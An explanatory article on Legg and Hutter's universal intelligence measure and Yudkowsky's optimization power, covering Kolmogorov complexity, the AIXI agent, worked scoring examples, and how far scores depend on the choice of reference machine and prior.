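# Universal intelligence and optimization power as formal definitions of intelligence

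## Intelligence as achieving goals, and the terms needed to formalize it

Universal intelligence and optimization power are two mathematical definitions of intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the first, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the second. Both start from the idea that intelligence is success at achieving goals. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) states that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives perceptions and sends actions. An environment is anything the agent has to deal with, from a game of tic-tac-toe to the whole world. In Yudkowsky's version, an intelligence steers the future toward outcomes it prefers. Both definitions have since become part of the debate over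 whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Legg and Hutter drew their definition from a survey of about seventy others by dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They identified three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an individual that interacts with an environment, it relates to how well the individual succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual can adapt when the goal or the environment changes.

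In *Universal Intelligence*, the paper that sets out their theory, Legg and Hutter (2007) traced these features through ten definitions by psychologists. W. V. Bingham wrote of "the ability of an organism to solve new problems", which requires an organism and something outside it. W. F. Dearborn wrote of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and Legg and Hutter reasoned that nobody can profit without having some goal. R. Pinter wrote of adapting to "relatively new situations in life", which implies that the individual cannot know its environment fully in advance. Legg and Hutter picked these ten definitions because they seemed to share a perspective, so their agreement partly results from the selection. Other psychologists defined intelligence by its ingredients. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning, among others. Legg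 and Hutter replied that intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and that a definition need not name them. Some agents might succeed through capacities that humans lack.

Legg and Hutter left the ingredients out of their definition because they wanted it to fit a fly, a dog, a robot or a chess program. Tests designed for humans suit these poorly. An IQ score places a person relative to a group of other people, but some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. Some IQ tests also include memory and arithmetic problems, which are trivial for a computer. Animals are hard to test for other reasons. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that relies on sight may underrate them. Experimenters also can't explain the goal of a test to a rat,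 so they reward the right behaviour with food. Legg and Hutter used rewards for machines too, since they could not assume that every machine understands language.

Legg and Hutter consider how an agent would do in many environments, whereas Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, looks at one outcome and considers how rarely chance would do as well. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which consists of very roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of those that are would serve a driver worse. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for example, would almost certainly stop it from working. The designers therefore hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure how powerfully something optimizes by how small a target it hits. He applied the idea to anything that does this, including natural selection, which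 has no mind. He kept the word "intelligence" for optimization that is also economical with resources.

The first proposal grew out of Hutter's theory of AIXI, an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can work out its actions exactly in every case. Legg and Hutter presented a short version of their measure as a poster at an AI conference in Edinburgh in 2005. A first full paper followed in April 2006 from the Swiss research institute IDSIA, and *Universal Intelligence* appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* on 10 November 2007. Yudkowsky wrote in blog posts that are now hosted on the forum LessWrong. He described humans and evolution as optimization processes in *Optimization and the Singularity* on 23 June 2008, then published *Optimization* on 13 September and *Measuring Optimization Power* on 27 October.

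Suppose one program plays perfect chess and can do nothing else, while another plays a hundred games rather badly. Defining intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments does not settle which program is more intelligent, because the definition doesn't specify how wide the range is or how much each environment counts. A formula has to specify both. It then places every agent on a single scale, at least in theory, and mathematicians can prove things about it. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter expected resistance, but hoped that a precise definition would improve the understanding of a "notoriously subjective and slippery concept". A year later they added that critics of an exact definition have no excuse for being vague themselves. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact optimization power for most real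 problems. He wanted an ideal against which to judge practical methods, as probability theory is for everyday reasoning. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, credits Legg and Hutter with showing that a measure of intelligence can be formalized at all.

The two formulas draw on a handful of ideas from computer science and probability, which the rest of this section explains.

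### Actions, observations and rewards

Legg and Hutter describe everything an agent does as an exchange of signals with its environment. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

The environment determines what earns the reward, so an agent that always seeks reward can still be given different goals. A dog that only wants treats will learn to sit or to fetch, depending on the trainer. Similarly, testing an agent at chess only requires an environment that rewards winning. AI researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning.

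Legg and Hutter illustrate the terms agent, action, observation and reward with the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the observation is how the coins land. The reward is one dollar for a correct guess and zero for a wrong one.

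With fair coins, 1 head comes up half the time, and 0 heads and 2 heads a quarter of the time each. Over ten rounds, a player who always guesses 1 can expect 5 dollars, one who always guesses 0 can expect 2.50, and one who guesses at random can expect about 3.33. An agent's *value* in an environment is the total reward it can expect there.

Formally, the agent is a rule, written $\pi$, that takes the history so far (every observation, reward and action) and gives a probability for each possible next action. The player who always guesses 1 is the rule that gives the guess 1 a probability of 1, whatever the history. The environment, written $\mu$, is a similar rule that takes the history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. These definitions don't depend on how the agent or environment works inside, so the agent could be a computer program or a person pressing keys.

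### Probabilities and priors

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if you flip two fair coins, the probabilities of getting 0, 1 and 2 heads are ¼, ½ and ¼. Yudkowsky's measure uses a *baseline distribution*, which gives the probabilities that outcomes would have if nothing were optimizing.

A *prior* is a set of weights on possible environments before any observations. In the Two Coins Game, the prior can affect when the player should change guesses. Suppose the player thinks that the coins may be fair, or that each may land heads 80 percent of the time, and gives these possibilities weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Two heads come up with probability 0.25 if the coins are fair and 0.64 if they are biased, so each double head multiplies the odds of bias by 0.64/0.25, or 2.56. The odds begin at 1 to 9. After two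 double heads in a row, guessing 1 is still very slightly better than guessing 2. After a third, the odds of bias are almost 2 to 1, and the player should switch to guessing 2.

A player who started with equal weights should have guessed 2 from the first round. Both players saw the same coins and calculated correctly.

In a two-coin game, one can choose some weights and see the results. Legg and Hutter needed weights for every environment a computer could simulate, and they based these weights on simplicity, measured in bits.

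### Logarithms and bits

The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get that number. Since $2^3 = 8$, the logarithm of 8 is 3. An outcome with a probability of one in eight is as unlikely as three heads in a row from a fair coin, and its improbability is 3 bits. In general, an outcome with probability $p$ has an improbability of

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits.}$$

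Twenty bits is about one in a million (exactly, one in 1,048,576).

One reason to count in bits is that the bits of independent events can be added, while their probabilities have to be multiplied. Two independent events that each have a one in a thousand chance have a one in a million chance of both happening, which is about 10 plus 10 bits. The other reason is that the numbers would otherwise soon become unmanageable. As *Measuring Optimization Power* points out, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. At the small end of the scale, forcing on a switch that is equally likely to be on or off produces an outcome that had a probability of one half, which is one bit.

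Bits also measure the length of a computer program, since a program is a string of 0s and 1s. The two uses are related because a 20-bit program is one of $2^{20}$ possible strings of that length, so twenty tosses of a fair coin have about a one in a million chance of producing it.

### Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so Legg and Hutter define length using Turing machines, the idealized computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. It can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as one laptop can run many programs. Legg and Hutter choose one universal machine, which they call the reference machine, and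 measure the length of every program on it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. For a string $x$, with $\mathcal{U}$ for the reference machine and $l(p)$ for the length of a program $p$,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}.$$

A short program can print a string of a trillion 0s by repeating a loop a trillion times. The number one trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write down, and the loop itself needs little more. A string of a trillion digits from tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string.

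Most strings are of the second kind. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n$ bits by more than 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand strings of $n$ bits can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

Choosing a different reference machine changes the complexities only within a limit. The new machine can run any program written for the old one by using a translator, so no string's complexity rises by more than the translator's length, which is the same for every string.

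An environment also has a complexity if it is *computable*, meaning that some program can produce its probabilities. A computable environment can still involve chance. No program can reliably predict a series of coin tosses, but a very short one can output the probability of heads, which is one half on each toss. The Two Coins Game is therefore a simple environment. An environment's complexity does not always match its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an immensely complicated environment that gives the highest reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly.

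### Preference orderings and utility functions

Yudkowsky's measure uses a *preference ordering* instead of rewards. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better each one is. For the owner of the Corolla, part of the ranking might be no car, then a car without a working air conditioner, then a car with one.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes that show how much better one is than another, as well as how they rank. *How Not to be Stupid*, a post from the same circle of blogs, notes that many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking. No car, a car without air conditioning and a car with it could have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, or of 0, 1 and 10. The ranking alone can't determine whether the owner should accept some gambles. Suppose she has the car without air conditioning, and someone offers to toss a fair coin for it. If it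 lands heads, she gets a car with air conditioning, and if it lands tails, she gets no car. The gamble has an expected utility of 5 on either set of numbers, so she should refuse if her current car has a utility of 9 and accept if it has a utility of 1.

Yudkowsky needs only an ordering of outcomes to judge a result that has already happened, because it is enough to know which outcomes would have been at least as good. To judge a plan whose result is still uncertain, he needs a utility function. Legg and Hutter need numbers from the start because they measure an agent's success by its expected total reward.

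## How universal intelligence scores an agent

An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its values in all computable environments, each multiplied by a weight that is larger for simpler environments. Legg and Hutter built this formula by expressing each part of their informal definition (a goal, success at achieving it, a wide range of environments) mathematically. Their reasons for rejecting the alternatives at each step explain most of the formula's form.

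### Measuring success in one environment

The formula represents the agent's goal as reward. A designer could instead build a goal into the agent, but then the agent would have only that goal, so nobody could test it on other goals.

Rewards arrive over time, so which agent scores higher can depend on when the rewards are added up. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. A second agent explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has a total of about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900.

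AI researchers usually handle this with a discount rate, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward $i$ cycles in the future by $\gamma^i$, so that later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and as 0.004 when it is a hundred cycles away. The agent's value is then

$$V_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left(\gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\right)}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots},$$

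where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$, $\mathbf{E}$ stands for the expected value, and dividing by the sum of the discounts keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the quick agent has a value of 0.9 and the explorer about 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the explorer wins by 0.94 to 0.9.

Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, but a discount rate $\gamma$ would have given them a different definition for each value of $\gamma$. They also objected that any fixed rate makes an agent shortsighted. At a rate of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one, just as looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They considered dividing the reward in cycle $i$ by $i^2$ instead. An agent would then look ahead in proportion to its age, as people seem to do, and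 nobody would have to choose a horizon.

In the end they chose something simpler, which was to admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total. The value is then just the expected sum of the rewards:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i \right) \le 1.$$

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays a dollar for every correct guess forever. It would qualify if a correct guess paid 50 cents in the first round, 25 cents in the second, and so on, halving each time. Always guessing 1 would then have a value of one half. Another version could pay one cent per correct guess for a hundred rounds and then stop. Both versions are in the range of environments, so the balance between early and late rewards now depends on the environment instead of on $\gamma$.

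In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter argued that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe. The limit on reward therefore applies to whatever does the interpreting. This was their reply to the objection that nothing requires the universe to limit an agent's reward.

Later versions of the theory bring back the choice of how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the agent a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, states that tasks without an end have no uniquely best balance between early and late rewards. So someone has to specify a horizon or a discounting scheme.

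### Choosing and weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter wanted the range of environments to be as wide as possible, because they saw flexibility as a defining feature of intelligence. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Legg and Hutter admit only computable environments, whose observations and rewards a computer could produce. No computer could run most of the possible rules for producing observations and rewards, because there are more such rules than finite descriptions, so nobody could use them to test an agent. Most would also have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. There are still infinitely many computable environments, with no upper limit on their complexity. Legg and Hutter argued that the restriction is minor, because there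 was no evidence that a Turing machine could not simulate the physical universe. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar assumption as widely accepted but not undisputed, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

An ordinary average would give every environment the same weight, but this is impossible with an infinite list. If the weight is above zero, however tiny, the weights add up to infinity. If it is zero, every agent scores zero. Some environments must therefore count more than others. (Equal weights cause trouble even on a finite list, because of the No Free Lunch theorem, by which, roughly, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems.)

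To decide which environments should count more, Legg and Hutter considered the agent's position. It doesn't know which environment it is in, and many different environments could have produced everything it has observed so far. Intelligence tests contain the same problem on a small scale. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, because the $k$th number seems to be $2k$. But the rule

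$$2k + 2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$$

also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. The test marks 10 as correct because it comes from the simpler rule. The principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter regard using it well as an important part of intelligence.

Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". After a dozen rounds, a sensible player will have settled on "Yes", not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who gives that answer in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer because it was the most likely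 to succeed given what the player knew. They therefore wanted a measure that rewards the use of Occam's razor on average, over many environments, even though it will sometimes lead to failure.

Simple environments therefore get more weight. A computer can list all the computable environments and number them, and an environment's complexity, $K(\mu)$, is the Kolmogorov complexity of its number. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, since a bit has two possible states, so an environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Legg and Hutter also use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to no more than 1, even though there are infinitely many of them.

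Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, although weighting them by difficulty might seem more natural. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, so their elaborate environment that always gives the maximum reward is complex but easy. They use complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations. An agent uses it to judge which environment it is in, and each candidate explanation describes the whole environment, including parts that turn out to be irrelevant to reward. The elaborate environment therefore has almost no weight. A simple environment that gives rewards regardless of what the agent does, such as a reward of 1 in the first cycle and nothing afterwards, has a large weight and adds the same amount to every agent's score.

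### The full sum, with an example

Putting these choices together gives the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$, which Legg and Hutter write with the Greek letter upsilon:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. For each environment $\mu$ in the set, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. The agent's score is the sum of the weighted values. Since no value exceeds 1 and the weights total no more than 1, every score lies between 0 and 1.

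Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist does well in the simplest, moderately well in the next and badly in the most complex. A specialist has mastered the most complex one and does poorly in the others.

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Weighted | Specialist's value | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
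| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.2 | 0.0063 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |
| **Score** | | | **0.216** | | **0.057** |

The generalist scores nearly four times as much as the specialist. The unweighted values add up to 1.4 for both agents, so the whole difference comes from the weighting, which favors simple environments.

The weights fall so steeply that the simplest environment supplies about 93 percent of the generalist's score. The specialist's perfect performance in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to its score, and it would gain about as much by raising its value in the 2-bit environment from 0.2 to 0.204. The full sum behaves similarly. Only finitely many environments fall below any given complexity, and the total contribution of the rest can be made as small as one likes by setting that threshold high enough. An agent with a very high score must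 therefore do well in most of the simple environments, and an agent can excel at a few complex tasks yet score close to zero.

### Ranking some simple agents

Legg and Hutter described a series of increasingly capable agents and argued that the formula ranks them in the expected order. They did not calculate the full score of any agent.

An agent that acts at random scores very low. It doesn't exploit even simple regularities, so its value is low in most environments, though its score stays above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. According to Legg and Hutter, only an agent that was trying to do badly would score lower. Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value at chess is very high, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess has a small weight. Its value is low in every other environment because it can only play chess.

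The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action for each observation. When an observation recurs, the agent takes the action with the highest average 90 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. Many environments, both simple and complex, have some structure that such a table can capture, and Legg and Hutter concluded that the table learner outscores both Deep Blue and the random agent. They did not compare Deep Blue and the random agent with each other.

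The table learner misses some simple patterns. Legg and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can go up or down and always observes the same blank. In cycle $k$ it receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ if its latest action differed from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, but the table learner can't learn this because its table doesn't take its previous action into account. Legg and Hutter introduce a learner with a longer memory, whose table also includes the last two actions, observations and rewards. It can represent the rule "after up, go down", and they argue that it can adapt to anything the first learner can.

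The alternation environment also shows why these rankings need care. Rewards begin in the third cycle, when the environment first has two actions to compare, so perfect alternation earns $\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots$, or 0.25 in total. A random agent switches half the time, so its expected total is 0.125. The first table learner does worse, with an expected total of only about 0.09 if its estimates start at zero and it breaks ties at random. As soon as a switch earns it a reward, it credits the reward to the action it switched to and keeps repeating that action, which earns nothing.

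Legg and Hutter wrote that the table learner beats the random agent in "almost all" environments, so one exception does not refute them. But beating it in almost all environments does not guarantee a higher total score, because the weights fall so quickly with complexity that a few failures in very simple environments could cancel successes in a great many complex ones. To prove the ranking, Legg and Hutter would have had to show that the weighted successes exceed the weighted failures, which they did not attempt.

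The longer memory needs a bigger table, which takes longer to fill. In an environment where "up" always earns more reward than "down", the first learner may therefore settle on "up" sooner and collect more reward. The longer memory may also help little in the alternation environment, where rewards shrink so fast that a learner needing ten cycles to find the pattern could gain at most about 0.001 from it. An environment whose rewards shrank more slowly would separate the two learners' scores better.

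The last agent in the series, the forward-looking learner, plans by choosing the action with the highest estimated reward over the next two cycles. Legg and Hutter test it with a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom or climb. Resting in cycle $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ and climbing gives none, but an agent at the top always slides down in the next cycle, whatever it does, and receives $2^{-k}$ for that cycle. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice. Both table learners consider only the next reward, so they usually rest, and they climb only when they pick that action at random. The forward-looking learner can identify climbing as the better choice, but it would fail on a taller slide that took two cycles to climb.

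Simple arithmetic shows that alternating and climbing are the best strategies in these two environments. The rankings of total scores rest on arguments about what happens "in general", in Legg and Hutter's phrase. They acknowledged that it is usually difficult to show in theory which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

Legg and Hutter could not place humans in the series either. A person should be able to spot and exploit the pattern in an extremely simple environment, but they found it hard to predict how well a person would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human sense organs, and an environment in this theory may send only strings of symbols. They suggested that a human's universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and said only experiments could settle the question.

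### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

AIXI scores highest because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter built around AIXI's equations.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, which is easiest to see by treating the score as the expected reward from a lottery. Someone draws an environment at random, with probability equal to its weight, and puts the agent in it without saying which one it is. If the weights total less than 1, the leftover probability is the chance that no environment is drawn and the agent gets no reward. The agent's expected total reward is the sum of each environment's probability multiplied by the agent's value there, which is $\Upsilon(\pi)$. The agent with the highest score is therefore the one that has the highest expected reward in this lottery, and AIXI is defined as that agent.

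*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), the current textbook on the theory, describes AIXI as a combination of Bayesian inference, algorithmic information theory and sequential decision theory, and as "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, supplies the initial weights. The agent uses Bayesian inference to revise the weights as evidence comes in, and sequential decision theory to choose actions whose consequences unfold over many steps.

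To revise the weights, AIXI multiplies each one by the probability that its environment gave to the agent's observations and rewards so far. Suppose this probability was 1/1000 for the 2-bit environment in the table, 1/10 for the 5-bit environment and 1 for the 10-bit environment. The new weights are 0.00025, about 0.0031 and about 0.001. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become probabilities of about 6, 72 and 22 percent. The 5-bit environment is still more probable than the 10-bit one because its initial weight was 32 times as large, while the 10-bit environment gave the observations and rewards only ten times the probability.

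AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Suppose that going left would earn 0.4 in the 5-bit environment and nothing in the other two, while going right would earn 1 in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other two. Going left has an expected reward of about 0.29 and going right about 0.22, so AIXI should go left. If going left earned only 0.3, AIXI should go right, even though it would still assign the 5-bit environment a much higher probability.

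In a real case the agent has to weigh up all its future actions as well as the next one. Hutter writes the whole calculation in one line, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles that is about to act in cycle $k$. If $x_i$ stands for the observation and reward that arrive together in cycle $i$, the agent's next action is

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\, =\, x_1 \dots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

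The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, produce a particular sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI learns because programs that contradict what has already happened drop out of this sum. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The rest of the line alternates between averaging over what the environment might send next ($\sum$) and picking the best action ($\max$), because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, but it judges each move by the opponent's most damaging reply, whereas AIXI averages over what might happen.

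The programs in this version are deterministic, but Hutter notes that mixtures of them cover environments that involve chance. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that it tries something unfamiliar when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later, and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

The agent with the highest score does not necessarily do best in every environment. Suppose there are only two environments, and the agent's first action decides its entire reward. In the 2-bit environment, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing, while in the 5-bit environment the rewards are reversed. Both look identical before the first action, so no agent can be sure of succeeding in both. AIXI would go left, for a score of 1/4. An agent that always went right would beat AIXI in the 5-bit environment but would score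 only 1/32. Genewein and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, but other agents may earn more in individual environments.

The word "maximum" also raises a technical difficulty in the 2007 definition. Without a horizon or a discount, the scores certainly have an upper limit, but it takes further argument to show that any agent reaches it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an environment that gives a reward only once, the first time the agent takes a certain action. If the agent does so at step $t$, the reward is $1 - 1/t$. The reward is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Every strategy that eventually acts is worse than one that waits a little longer, so no strategy is best. The total reward never exceeds 1, so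 the environment satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition. A fixed lifetime removes the problem, because the best strategy is then to act at the last step.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter also made a stronger claim, reporting a proof that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour in any environment where a general agent can do so. Later work is more cautious. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI the most intelligent agent possible only "in a sense", and lists several competing notions of optimality, some too strong for any agent to meet and some too weak to be useful. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a badly chosen prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. AIXI would still have the highest score, because the score uses the same prior, which depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in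 *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that this dependence makes the score "entirely subjective".

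## How far the score depends on the choice of prior

An agent's universal intelligence depends on the prior, which determines how much each environment counts. The prior depends on the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter did not specify one. Changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. With some machines, AIXI scores near the bottom of the scale, or an agent that does nothing scores near the top.

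### The No Free Lunch objection

Legg and Hutter name Bruce Edmonds among the critics who argued that universal intelligence is impossible in principle. This argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all optimization algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight.

A small guessing game shows why. Someone writes down three binary digits, and the agent guesses them one at a time, seeing each digit after guessing it. One agent, the repeater, guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will recur. Another, the switcher, also guesses 0 first but then always guesses that the digit will change. If all eight possible sequences have the same weight, every agent gets 1.5 digits right on average, because whatever digits have appeared so far, half of the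 sequences still possible continue with 0 and half with 1.

Now suppose 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six sequences share the rest equally. The repeater averages about 1.83 correct guesses and the switcher about 1.17. If the extra weight goes to 010 and 101 instead, the two averages swap.

Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure because its weights are unequal. They acknowledged that a similar theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, which would suggest their definition was too broad, but they knew of no such result.

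*General intelligence test*, a post on LessWrong, gives a more intuitive argument that no agent can be truly general, because a smarter being could always design an environment that penalizes a particular algorithm. But Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require an agent to succeed in every environment, and failing in one takes at most that environment's weight from its score.

The reply to the No Free Lunch objection is correct, but it makes the measure depend heavily on the weights. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proved a No Free Lunch theorem for a finite version of the measure. Its environments have a fixed number of states and never return to a state they have left, and environments of the same size have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must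 weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Many sets of weights would do that, and as the guessing game shows, they can favor different agents.

### What the invariance theorem protects

Legg and Hutter's main safeguard against an arbitrary choice of machine is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ there is a number $c$ such that, for every environment $\mu$,

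$$|K_U(\mu) - K_{U'}(\mu)| \le c.$$

The number $c$ is the length of the longer of the two machines' translators, so switching machines multiplies or divides any weight by at most $2^c$.

This limit is too loose to guarantee that rankings stay the same when the machine changes. In the earlier example of the generalist and the specialist, the three environments had complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. If a second machine gives them complexities of 10, 5 and 2 bits, no complexity changes by more than 8 bits.

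| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Complexities of the three environments | 2, 5 and 10 bits | 10, 5 and 2 bits |
| Generalist's score | 0.216 | 0.041 |
| Specialist's score | 0.057 | 0.256 |

The generalist scores nearly four times as much as the specialist on the first machine but less than a sixth as much on the second, although neither agent has changed. The theorem guarantees the same ranking on both machines only if one agent's score is more than $2^{2c}$ times the other's, because changing machines could lower one score by a factor of $2^c$ and raise the other by the same factor. If $c$ is 8 bits, one score must be more than 65,536 times the other.

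In 2007 Legg and Hutter claimed that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". In the same list of properties, they conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. These statements can both be true only if there is an objective way to choose the machine, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant one.

The invariance theorem is much more useful for prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that a predictor using a universal prior on a computable sequence of bits makes a limited number of mistakes, and that changing the machine raises this limit only by a constant. Over an endless sequence, a fixed number of extra mistakes hardly matters. But an agent can lose all future reward through one mistake. It also never sees the results of actions it avoids, so it may never correct a bad prior about them.

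Hibbard showed how easily someone could bias the measure deliberately. To make chess decide the score, they could choose a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces the chess environment, any ordinary program runs if ten zeros are put in front of it, and nothing else runs. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, while all the other environments together have at most 1/1024. If Deep Blue has a value of 0.9 at chess, it scores at least 0.45. An agent with a value of 0.5 at chess and perfect results everywhere else scores no more than about 0.251. The machine is still universal, and ordinary programs are only ten bits longer on it. Hibbard's construction works for any environment, and the weight left for the others can be made as small as one likes.

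Rigging the measure is easy because a few environments can supply most of the score. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander objected that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. He did not calculate how much of the score these simpler environments supply, and the amount must vary with the machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but can also nearly double the number of environments, so the complex ones may add up to more than their individual weights suggest. However, as Hibbard notes, finitely many environments supply nearly all of the score on any machine, and the choice of machine determines which ones.

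### Two priors that mislead AIXI

Leike and Hutter asked how badly AIXI could behave if someone chose its reference machine carelessly or maliciously. In their version of the theory, each reward is between 0 and 1, and discounting keeps an agent's value in the same range. They combine all the environments, weighted by the prior, into a single environment called the *mixture*, so an agent's score is its value in the mixture. A prior counts as universal if it gives every environment some weight, so a universal prior can put nearly all its weight on one environment.

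Their *indifference prior* makes all agents equally good. Suppose an agent lives for $m$ cycles and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. On the rigged machine, every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine reverses the agent's action before passing it to the environment. Every setting of these bits adds the same length to the program, so all settings have the same weight.

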